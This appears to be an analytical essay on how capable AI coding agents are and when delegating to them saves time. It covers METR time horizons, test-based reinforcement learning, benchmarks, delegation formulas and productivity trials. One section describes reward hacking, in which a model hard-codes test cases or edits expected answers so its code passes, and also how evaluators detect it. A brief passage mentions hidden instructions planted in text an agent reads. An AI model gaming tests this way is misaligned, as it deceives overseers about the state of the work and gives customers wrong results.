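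In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported METR's results from a harder set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task that models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months. METR (2026) calculated in January that the doubling time had averaged about seven months since 2019.

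The growth rate of models' time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. In March, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

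For any one task, length is a weaker guide than the smooth curve suggests. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Something other than length separated its consistent successes from its consistent failures. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Many small fixes and updates probably fall in that 2-to-30-minute range, where the time a job takes a developer is almost no help in predicting whether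 an agent can do it.

### The same lengths in real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. In November OpenAI published estimated success rates for work that its own researchers give to agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the share of tasks agents completed without human intervention rose between March and October, from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours.

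Fitting METR's curve to the two October figures, with each band placed at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 2.2 hours, compared with about a working week on METR's tasks. The same calculation for March gives about 50 minutes, so the horizon on OpenAI's own work also grew quickly. The implied 80 per cent horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are weak because each curve is fitted to only two points, and the 80 per cent values lie far outside the range of task lengths that OpenAI reported.

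Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reaches a similar figure by a different method. Naam used a general index of AI capability to estimate what METR's method would give for the best models on 1 September, and got an 80 per cent horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times the horizon of about 12 minutes that Naam calculates from OpenAI's internal data. The ratio falls to 33 when Naam compares matching models.

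Naam's essay replies to critics who object that some of the tasks in such data may be impossible. The objection is stronger for the 80 per cent horizon than for the 50 per cent one. If a fifth of the tasks that employees hand over are impossible as requested, success can't rise above 80 per cent even on five-minute tasks, and the 80 per cent horizon stays near zero however good the model gets. The gap at 50 per cent, between 2.2 hours and a working week, is harder to explain by impossible tasks. It is a factor of about 18, or a little over four doublings. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a forecaster who used METR's horizon alone to date the automation of work like OpenAI's would be about 15 months early.

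### Automatic checking

The tasks in METR's original suite all come with a program that can tell success from failure. Such programs also make it possible to train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and its makers reward the attempts that work. For code, the reward usually comes from running tests. A simple version of the method has the model make $n$ attempts at a task, $y_1$ to $y_n$, and changes its parameters $\theta$ in the direction

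$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \left(R_k - \bar{R}\right) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_k)$$

where $R_k$ is 1 if attempt $k$ passes the tests and 0 if it fails, $\bar{R}$ is the share of attempts that passed, and $\pi_\theta(y_k)$ is the probability the model gave to that attempt. The gradient term $\nabla_\theta$ is the change in the parameters that would make the attempt more likely. Suppose two attempts out of eight pass. Each of them gets a weight of +0.75 and becomes more likely, while each failure gets −0.25 and becomes less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Training of this kind therefore improves a model most on work that it can already do some of the time and for which a reliable test exists.

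Software has an unusual amount of work that can be checked automatically, because developers have been writing tests for decades for their own reasons. A computer can run these tests millions of times at little cost. Rewarding a model for a design that is easy to maintain would require an expert's opinion or a two-year wait to find out. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, attributes the gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which it says is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

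AI developers can also create checkable tasks. *SWE-Nexus* (Yu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes training systems that plant bugs in working code and reward a model for repairing them. The paper's own benchmark, also called SWE-Nexus, is built automatically. AI agents pick test files in an existing project and trace which functions each one runs. The process then removes the bodies of those functions and keeps the task only if the original code passes every test and the stripped version fails at least one. The model being tested gets a written description of the missing behaviour and must rebuild it without seeing the tests.

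The benchmark has 600 tasks from 105 projects in six programming languages. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, completing 37.8 per cent in one attempt. Yu and colleagues grade difficulty by the number of test files and the number of lines that the original code would restore. Opus 4.8 completed 80.4 per cent of the easy tasks, which have at most three test files and 300 changed lines, but only 17.3 per cent of the hard ones, which have at least seven files or 1,000 lines. Large tasks were harder even though all 600 are equally checkable in principle. The results leave out the newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which would probably score higher.

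Tests also help while an agent is working, because it can run them, see what failed and try again. Opus 4.8 completed 45 per cent of the SWE-Nexus tasks, counting a task as done if any of four attempts passed. A user could get the same benefit from repeated attempts only with a test good enough to pick out the correct one. Where no test exists, a person has to compare the attempts, which adds to the time it takes to use an agent.

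The evidence that being able to check the results helps models succeed is still partly circumstantial. Code is testable, but it is also plentiful and valuable to the companies that build the models, and any of these properties could have sped up progress.

### Passing the test without meeting the goal

Tests check a few cases, and developers treat the results as evidence about the rest. Suppose the tests for a function that calculates shipping costs cover three orders. A model could write code that recognises those orders and returns the expected amounts, which would pass the tests but give every other customer a wrong price. An agent with access to the test files could also pass by changing the expected answers. Reinforcement learning that rewards passing tests gives these shortcuts the same reward as a correct solution. If the model finds a shortcut more often than a correct solution, training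 makes the shortcut more common.

Evaluators call this reward hacking and guard against it. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, then has several people review them and correct the scores. SWE-Nexus keeps the scoring tests hidden, applies the model's changes in a clean copy of the project, and restores the tests from a trusted source before running them. Most companies' test suites lack these protections because they are meant to catch honest mistakes by colleagues.

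Even code that passes the tests without gaming them can fall short of being usable. METR (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet issues from established software projects, and its code passed the maintainers' own tests 38 per cent of the time, plus or minus 19 points. Reviewers then checked the submissions by hand for problems the tests didn't cover: missing tests for major components, missing or wrong documentation, formatting errors, and code that was verbose, brittle or hard to read. A submission counted as mergeable only if it had none of these problems. METR concluded that automatic scoring overestimates what agents can do, and later described the drop in performance under the fuller assessment as substantial.

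SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark that gives a model real GitHub issues and grades its patches with the project's tests, has the same weakness. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers rejected half of the patches that had passed, because of poor code quality or broken conventions. If the same share applied to a model with 80 per cent of its patches passing the tests, only 40 per cent would be mergeable. Merge rates for real pull requests are a different measure, because they also depend on which tasks developers choose to give the model.

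In scientific software, tests can miss problems more serious than untidy code. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes eight cases in which OpenAI and academic partners used agents to update and speed up ageing research tools. Much of the work moved from writing code to verifying the results. Comparing new output with old can show that a faster program gives the same numbers, but not that the original numbers were scientifically right.

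### Specifications and unwritten knowledge

An agent can only pursue a goal that someone has described or that it can infer. The task descriptions in SWE-Nexus are far more complete than most issues, covering inputs, outputs, boundary cases, default settings, error handling and side effects. Models still failed most of the tasks, so a good specification isn't sufficient, though practitioners treat it as close to necessary. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 experienced developers work with agents and surveyed another 99. Twelve of the 13, and 43 of those surveyed, said prompts need clear context and explicit instructions. One of them supplied filenames, variables and error messages to keep the changes small and specific.

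The developers in that study considered agents suitable for well-described, straightforward tasks and unsuitable for complex ones. This finding is dated, since models have improved a great deal since the autumn of 2025. Huang and colleagues recruited respondents from users of AI-related GitHub projects, who are likely to be enthusiasts, so their reservations about complex work are stronger evidence than their praise for agents. OpenAI described the best systems in similar terms a year later. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

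Some of what a specification leaves out is knowledge that the team has never written down. Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge needs a distinction here that the 2003 theory did not. Some tacit knowledge is widely shared and its results are public. Models can learn what readable Python looks like, for example, from the many examples available. Other tacit knowledge is held by only a few people. They may know, for example, that the billing module breaks if anyone changes it at the end of the month, or that a customer relies on what looks like a bug. Public code doesn't contain this knowledge, and an agent can read the team's whole codebase without finding it.

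METR bases its human times on professionals who start its tasks without background knowledge, as a new employee or a freelancer would. It therefore advises against treating an eight-hour horizon as the ability to do what someone who knows the project does in eight hours. An experienced maintainer might finish the same job in a fraction of the time, so a task that takes the maintainer an hour may count as several hours on METR's scale. This would explain some of the gap between METR's horizons and OpenAI's internal figures if OpenAI's estimates of human effort assume people who know the code.

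A team can reduce a task's dependence on unwritten knowledge, though it can't change the task's length. If someone records the billing module's quirks in a file that the agent reads, the same task becomes easier for the agent. Writing down a project's conventions simplifies the agent's surroundings, much like the simplification that Autor, Levy and Murnane saw on assembly lines.

### The amount of training data

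A model should do better on kinds of work that appear often in its training data. Repetition, one of the meanings of "routine", probably helps indirectly, because work that thousands of teams have done leaves thousands of examples. The simplest test would be to compare programming languages, since some have far more public code than others. The SWE-Nexus results don't fit this prediction. Averaged over 12 models and three sets of agent software, models completed 37.1 per cent of tasks in Java and only 12.7 per cent in JavaScript, one of the most common languages on GitHub. The tasks come from different projects and may differ in difficulty, so the comparison doesn't rule out an effect of training data, but it does show that a forecaster can't rank tasks by the popularity of their language.

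Training data made for a particular kind of task may matter more than the total amount of data. *How to game the METR plot*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI companies can hire vendors to produce more training tasks of the sort METR uses. It points out that many of METR's longer tasks were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning exercises, which OpenAI had said it was targeting for its coding models. Only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered for the best models of the time, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon considerably. On this view, the horizon partly measures where companies have spent their training budgets. The models' ability on those tasks would still be real, but it would be a poor guide to how they perform on tasks that no company has paid to train them for.

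In the extreme case, the training data contain the test itself. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench that it released in 2024 and that was widely used in the industry. One reason, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), was that the issues and their solutions come from public projects, and models had increasingly seen them in training. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, which uses longer changes with explicit requirements. A high score on SWE-bench Verified is now weak evidence that a model could fix an unfamiliar bug, which also makes forecasts based on the rapid rise in those scores less reliable.

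### Results by type of task

Results from late 2026 vary widely by type of work, even within one company. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at 25 per cent of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research institute. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

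| Kind of work | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | OpenAI's estimate, in EconoTimes |
| Writing inference and serving code | 25% | OpenAI's estimate, in EconoTimes |
| Rebuilding missing functions, easy | 80.4% | Claude Opus 4.8, in Yu and colleagues |
| Rebuilding missing functions, medium | 32.9% | Claude Opus 4.8, in Yu and colleagues |
| Rebuilding missing functions, hard | 17.3% | Claude Opus 4.8, in Yu and colleagues |
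| Work tasks at a research institute | No model met the employee standard | Six models, in Hong |

Scores can't be compared across rows, because the tasks and the definition of success differ from row to row. But scores vary widely within each source, and treating "coding" as a single category would hide that variation.

Ranking the tasks in the invented developer's week by these features gives a different order from either scoring method. Updates and boilerplate stay at the top, because existing tests can check them and the goal is clear. Debugging probably comes next when somebody can reproduce the fault, since a reproducible fault is both a specification and a test. New features follow, small ones well ahead of large ones, and they depend on someone saying precisely what is wanted. Writing tests, which both methods placed in the top group, may belong lower, because an agent can easily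 write tests that pass, but it is harder to check whether they would catch a real fault. Design and review remain last, mainly because their quality is slow to show and depends on knowledge of the project.

### Work that needs judgement

METR's November update also included research tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scoring an argument presumably takes an expert far less than a working week, so the task's length alone would have suggested that the best models could do it easily.

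METR graded newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design tasks, up from "clearly below" for models a year earlier. But Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, so forecasters have no doubling time to apply to them.

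## When handing a task to an agent saves time

An agent may be able to do a task without saving anyone time. A person has to explain the task and check the result, and if that takes longer than doing the work, the person should keep the task. The task framework's cost rule accounts for this by including that time in the agent's cost. The harder part is estimating how much human time a delegated task takes when the agent sometimes fails.

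### The rule for a single step

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, give a simple formula. They divide production into steps, each a piece of work in an ordered workflow, such as writing a test or reviewing a change. By hand, a step takes a developer $t_M$ minutes. If an agent does it, the developer spends $t_A$ minutes on each attempt, writing the prompt and checking the result, and the attempt succeeds with probability $q$. The developer keeps trying until one succeeds, which takes $1/q$ attempts on average. Delegating therefore saves time if

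$$\frac{t_A}{q} < t_M$$

Suppose a small fix takes 8 minutes by hand, and prompting an agent and checking its work take 6 minutes per attempt. If the agent succeeds 70 per cent of the time and the developer retries until it does, delegating takes 8.6 minutes on average, so doing the fix by hand is faster. At a 90 per cent success rate, delegating takes 6.7 minutes on average and saves time.

The break-even success rate is $t_A/t_M$, or 75 per cent for this fix. If the fix took 40 minutes by hand and checking still took 6, the break-even rate would be 15 per cent. An agent can therefore be worth using on long tasks even if it usually fails, as long as its failures are quick to spot. OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks in October. At that rate, delegating a three-hour task saves time if prompting and checking take less than 83 minutes per attempt. For inference and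 serving code, where the agents succeeded 25 per cent of the time, prompting and checking would have to take less than a quarter of the manual time.

The formula assumes that each new attempt has the same chance of success, which is often wrong. GPT-5 failed every attempt at some of METR's tasks, and a developer who kept retrying those would never finish. But the rule also holds for a developer who tries the agent once and does the work by hand if it fails. This takes $t_A + (1-q)\,t_M$ minutes on average, which is less than $t_M$ under exactly the same condition. For the small fix, the average is 8.4 minutes at a 70 per cent success rate and 6.8 at 90 per cent.

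What counts as human time is less clear. *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Code took between 7 and 21 minutes on each of three tasks. A developer who does other work meanwhile loses only a little time to the interruption, while one who watches should add the wait to $t_A$. A colleague may also have to do the check, and Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found that review times rose after firms adopted agents. But a developer can let the agent do several steps in a row and check only the last one, which spreads the time spent on one check over all of them.

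### Errors that pass the check

In this model the developer recognises every failure, but real checks miss some. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) mentions a physicist who was supervising a coding agent and noticed that one of its calculations was physically invalid, although it had passed the numerical tests. A reviewer who knew less physics might have accepted it.

Adding a term for such errors gives

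$$\frac{t_A}{q} + \delta c < t_M$$

where $\delta$ is the extra probability, compared with doing the work by hand, that the finished work contains a defect, and $c$ is the number of minutes it takes to deal with that defect later. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses the same two quantities to calculate a break-even defect cost. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra defects per hundred tasks, it is worth using only if a defect costs less than 600 minutes.

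At a 90 per cent success rate, delegating the small fix saves 1.3 minutes. Suppose it also lets through one extra defect per hundred fixes. In a prototype that only the team uses, a defect might take half an hour to deal with. In a payment system, it might take 40 hours, because somebody has to trace the wrong charges and refund customers.

| Minutes per fix (invented figures) | Prototype | Payment system |
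|---|---|---|
| Prompting and checking, with retries | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Expected cost of extra defects | 0.3 | 24.0 |
| **Total with the agent** | **7.0** | **30.7** |
| By hand | 8.0 | 8.0 |

The agent should handle the fix in the prototype but not in the payment system, though it is equally capable in both. This result also depends on how often the developer makes mistakes, so knowing that agents make mistakes in critical code isn't enough to decide. If fixes done by hand contained just as many defects, $\delta$ would be zero and the agent would be the better choice in both cases.

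A sensible developer would also check the payment code more carefully. Lijo models this by assuming that a defect, if there is one, takes $\kappa$ minutes to find on average and $R$ minutes to repair. If a share $d$ of the agent's drafts are defective, the checking time that minimises total cost is

$$V = \kappa \ln\frac{d}{d^{*}}, \qquad d^{*} = \frac{\kappa}{c - R}$$

and when $d$ is below $d^{*}$, checking isn't worthwhile at all. Take $\kappa$ as 5 minutes, $R$ as 10, and the defect costs from the example. The threshold $d^{*}$ is then 25 per cent for the prototype and 0.2 per cent for the payment system. If one draft in ten is defective, the developer should accept the prototype code unread but spend 19 minutes checking the payment code, more than twice as long as the fix takes by hand.

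In this model, as long as checking is worthwhile, the share of finished work with a defect stays at $d^{*}$, however good the agent is. A better agent makes fewer errors, but the developer then spends less time checking, and the two effects cancel out. Each tenfold fall in the agent's error rate saves about 11.5 minutes of checking but doesn't make the payment system any more reliable until the agent is so good that checking is no longer worthwhile. Anything that makes defects quicker to find, such as better tests, does reduce the number that get through. The exact cancellation depends on how the model represents the search for defects, and Lijo shows that it doesn't hold under other assumptions.

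Developers can also trust an agent too much. Lijo considers a case where a defect takes 600 minutes to deal with and the developer believes the agent's error rate is a tenth of its true value. If the true rate is high enough, the developer appears to save about 12 minutes per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall once someone has dealt with the extra defects. A trial that measures time only until the developer submits the work would record this as a gain.

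Some evidence suggests that working with agents doesn't make people check less carefully. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in 103 projects before and after agents arrived. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but the same happened in projects with no agent activity, so agents probably weren't the cause. The developers' testing habits improved slightly.

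In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a small web game, randomly giving them either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. The students with the agent finished faster and more accurately, but did much worse on questions about their own code. Those who accepted the agent's edits automatically tended to understand least. A developer who doesn't understand the code will presumably take longer to find its defects and to change it by hand later. The agent ran on GPT-4.1, an old model by now, but users of a better model wouldn't necessarily read more of the code.

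### Trials that measured speed

Researchers can test whether AI saves time by randomly choosing which developers can use it, or which tasks they can use it for. The best-known trials tested tools that are now several generations old, so their results are more useful for showing when AI saves time than for estimating how much it saves today.

For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) hired 95 freelance programmers in the spring of 2022 and asked them to write a simple web server in JavaScript. About half could use GitHub Copilot, which was then an autocomplete tool. The researchers timed each programmer until the code passed 12 supplied tests. Among those who finished, the Copilot group took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161. The conditions were about as favourable as the delegation rule allows. Checking took almost no time because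 the tests already existed, the task was a common one, and faster programmers earned more. The trial didn't measure the quality of the code.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combines three experiments from 2022 and 2023, in which 4,867 developers did their ordinary work rather than an artificial task. The experiments took place at Microsoft, Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer, and each company gave a random group access to Copilot before the rest. Developers who used it completed 26 per cent more pull requests a week, and less experienced developers gained more. If their hours and the size of their pull requests stayed the same, they spent about 21 per cent less time on each one. But the experiments didn't record time, and developers with Copilot may have split their work into smaller pieces. The estimate is also imprecise,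 partly because many developers didn't take up the offer. At Microsoft, only 8.5 per cent of those with access signed up in the first two weeks.

METR's trial in early 2025 avoided the problem of changing task sizes. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks before the researchers randomly chose which ones allowed AI. Most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They logged their own time, including time spent on changes after review. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed.

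The delegation rule helps explain why. These developers knew their code so well that $t_M$ was low, and the slowdown was larger on the kinds of task they knew best. The success rate was also low, as developers accepted less than 44 per cent of what the AI generated, and most reported making major changes to clean it up. They also said the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects, which average 1.1 million lines of code. Becker and colleagues caution that the trial was too small to establish the effect of any single factor.

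AI can slow work by 19 per cent on average and still speed up some tasks. Lijo reanalysed the data and found that AI could have helped on between 3 and 82 per cent of the tasks. The range is so wide because each task was done only once, either with AI or without it. A forecaster therefore learns little from the average about which tasks to delegate.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code were spreading. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI now seemed to save time, but considers the data unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided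 submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. The trial thus lost tasks for which the rule most strongly favours delegation, and METR thinks its estimates probably understate the time saved. A cut in pay from 150 to 50 dollars an hour may also have made developers more selective.

| Trial | Tools | What changed with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Autocomplete, 2022 | 56% less time | 21% to 89% less |
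| Cui and colleagues | Autocomplete, 2022–23 | 26% more pull requests | about 6% to 46% more |
| METR, first trial | Chat and early agents, 2025 | 19% more time | 2% to 39% more |
| METR, second trial, returning developers | Agents, from August 2025 | 18% less time | 38% less to 9% more |
| METR, second trial, new developers | Agents, from August 2025 | 4% less time | 15% less to 9% more |

Agents also make time harder to measure. Some developers in the second trial worked on another task while the agent ran, and found it hard to say how long either had taken. Newer trials mostly measure output instead. Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, randomly assigned 6,806 employees of an Indian IT firm to work with no AI, a weaker model or a choice of models that included stronger ones. Each employee had two 3.5-hour blocks of seven programming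 tasks, and hidden tests scored the code. The requirements came as a formal specification in one block and as a conversation with a non-technical person in the other, so the experiment can show how much an agent's usefulness depends on a clear description. The August registry entry gives no results.

*Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a trial in which Anthropic offered Claude Code to 400 randomly chosen social scientists. Over the next six months, this group started 14 per cent more empirical projects than the control group but didn't submit or post more papers than it did. None of these trials reliably measures how much time current agents save experienced developers on their own projects.

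### Developers' own estimates

Developers' own estimates of the time they save are a poor substitute for such a figure. In METR's first trial, developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed that it had cut it by 20 per cent, but it had added 19 per cent. Their forecasts of how long each task would take were fairly informative, so their error was specifically about the effect of AI. Outside experts in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting savings of nearly 40 per cent.

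The freelancers in the 2022 experiment, by contrast, underestimated how much time they saved. They estimated a 35 per cent gain in productivity, equivalent to taking 26 per cent less time, but the measured saving was 56 per cent. A forecaster therefore can't correct self-reports by subtracting a fixed amount.

Reported gains have since become much larger. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, 87 of them software engineers, between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of the work rose by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on how METR phrased the question. Speed can increase more than value because people take on work they wouldn't have bothered with before. If a researcher uses an agent to build a dashboard in one hour that would have taken ten hours by hand, the work went ten times as fast. But if the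 dashboard was worth only two hours of the researcher's time, the agent saved one hour, not nine.

METR is cautious about even the lower numbers. Only about 2 per cent of the people it emailed responded. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgements, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

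Records of agent use don't rely on people's memory, but they have the same problem with the choice of tasks. METR analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its staff and estimated that the staff completed the work 1.5 to 13 times as fast as they would have by hand. It treats these figures as a loose upper limit. People give agents the tasks on which they expect to save the most time, so the savings on those tasks overstate the gain across all their work.

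### Costs between capability and deployment

The delegation rule leaves out money because Demirer, Horton and colleagues set the price of each use to zero, as under a flat subscription. Where firms pay by use, the price can matter. In the test of Claude Code on three tasks, the agent processed between 0.6 and 2.7 million tokens per task. Tokens are the fragments of text by which providers usually charge. At a hypothetical average price of 2 dollars per million tokens, the largest task would cost 5.40 dollars. That equals 3.6 minutes of work for a developer who costs 90 dollars an hour, but 18 minutes for one who costs 18 dollars an hour. So the same agent, like Nissan's robots, can be worth using in one country but not in another. In the Indian experiment, participants with AI had a spending limit of 100 dollars per block, or about 29 dollars an hour.

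Security affects both sides of the rule. To trace a fault in a running system, an agent may need the system's logs, a copy of its data and permission to execute commands. Each kind of access increases the damage a mistake can do. An attacker could also hide instructions in text the agent reads, such as a public issue. A firm can confine the agent to an isolated machine without passwords or customer data, but the agent is then less likely to succeed at tasks that need them.

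Liability also keeps people involved. A company that charges its customers twice has to refund them whoever wrote the code, so it may insist that a named person approve each change, even when the agent's record makes this seem unnecessary. GitHub requires someone other than the requester to approve an agent's pull request, so delegating a task there also takes up a second person's time.

Integration, the work of connecting an agent to a firm's systems, takes a mostly fixed amount of time, however many tasks the firm then delegates. *The Customer Is the Builder* cites SaaSBench, a benchmark on which agents still struggle to configure and connect business systems with many components, so people have to do some of that work. *Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* (2026), a case study of one developer, concludes that how fast agents can safely work depends on how mature the controls around them are. Somebody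 has to build those controls first. If setting up an agent takes two working weeks (4,800 minutes) and each delegated task saves 1.3 minutes, the firm needs about 3,700 tasks to recover the time. If each task saves half an hour, it needs 160.

Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) based an earlier objection to exposure scores on such costs. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, they asked which tasks would be worth automating with computer vision, software that interprets images. One example is a small bakery whose five bakers spend about 6 per cent of their time checking ingredients by eye. A camera system could do this, but it would save only about 14,000 dollars a year in wages, far less than it would cost to build and maintain. They estimated that US firms would find it worthwhile to automate only 23 per cent of exposed vision work, measured by wages.

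Acemoglu applied that share to AI in general. Multiplying it by the roughly one fifth of work that exposure scores count as exposed gives 4.6 per cent, which Fortune reports as his estimate of the share of US tasks that AI will make more efficient. It is doubtful that a figure for vision applies to coding agents, because the bakery would have to pay for a system built for its own ingredients, while a software firm can rent a model that somebody else has already trained. For coding agents, the objection to automating a task is less the cost of building the system than the human time and errors that come with each task.

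The 2023 rubric already allows for some of this. A task scores 1 only if the model at least halves the time at equal quality, whereas the delegation rule requires only that it save some time. If the raters were right about a task, delegating it should save time. But they had to imagine how long prompting and checking would take, and the rubric leaves out the work of setting up the agent and the fact that a defect matters more in a payment system than in a prototype. The rubric can also give a 0 to tasks worth delegating. At a 90 per cent success rate, the agent cuts the time for the small fix by 17 per cent, so the fix would score 0 even though a developer with a prototype to finish should hand it over.

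## What developers hand to coding agents

The delegation rule identifies the tasks developers should hand to an agent, while records of agent use show which tasks they do hand over. These records can therefore be used to test forecasts based on the routine rule, the 2023 rubric or task features. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model read each transcript and assigned the session to one of nine kinds of work. The table combines some of these kinds.

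| Kind of work | Share of sessions |
|---|---|
| Fixing something broken | 26% |
| Building something new | 25% |
| Operating software: deploying, configuring, monitoring | 17% |
| Understanding an existing system, or planning a change | 14% |
| Analysing data, or writing documents and presentations | 13% |
| Testing code, or orchestrating other agents and pipelines | 5% |

The labels seem fairly reliable for coding. In more than 90 per cent of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code, automatic records showed that the code had changed.

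Over seven months, fixing fell from 33 to 19 per cent of sessions, while operating software rose from 14 to 21 per cent, and data analysis and writing together rose from about 10 to 20 per cent. A forecast based only on who writes code would have missed most of this growth.

Fixing made up a smaller share of sessions in April than in October, but agents still worked on more bugs if the total number of sessions grew by more than 74 per cent. Better models may have left fewer mistakes for later sessions to fix. The remaining bugs may also have been harder. Anthropic estimated what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace, and the value of a fixing session rose by about 32 per cent. These estimates are coarse, but they rose for almost every kind of work.

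The study excludes sessions started by a script or another program, which Anthropic says make up a substantial share of activity. Those sessions are the closest to automation in the strict sense, so the figures mostly describe people working with an agent.

### Planning and execution

Anthropic also had a model list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished) and 20 per cent of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run).

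This division differs from the one in the routine rule. The 2003 theory would leave people to decide how to structure a new feature or where to look for a bug, but in these sessions Claude made most of the choices about how to write the code. People chose the goal, whether or not the work that followed was routine. Their true share of planning is probably higher than 70 per cent, because teams also plan in meetings and issues before a session starts.

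Claude took around ten actions per prompt on average, such as reading a file or running a test, but the number varied with the user's expertise. It typically took about five for users whom the model rated as novices at the task and twelve for experts. The rating reflected how precisely users gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. It was specific to the task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar language counted as a novice.

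Users with more expertise also succeeded more often. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if a model judged that the person had achieved their aim and the transcript contained hard evidence, such as passing tests or a commit. Novice sessions met this standard 15 per cent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for sessions rated intermediate or higher, after adjusting for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and whether the user worked in software. Novices achieved at least partial success in 77 per cent of sessions, and everyone else in 91 to 92 per cent. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code 19 per cent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else. One weakness is that expertise and success were rated from the same transcript, so a session that went smoothly could make its user look more expert.

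Occupation mattered less. Among sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34 per cent of the time and people in other occupations 29 per cent. Each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven percentage points of the software group. This suggests that the distinction between programmers and other workers, on which occupational exposure scores depend, is a poor guide to who can get working code from an agent. Because each group chose its own projects, the comparison doesn't show that an accountant can do a software engineer's job.

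### Larger requests and uneven adoption

People use OpenAI's agent Codex for a similarly broad range of work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares its use by people with personal accounts, people at organisations with business accounts, and OpenAI's staff. In all three groups, the leading categories involved software: engineering operations, writing code, understanding code, managing applications and validating changes. Only one of these consists mainly of producing new code. Outside organisations concentrated more on coding, while OpenAI's staff also used Codex heavily for research and business workflows.

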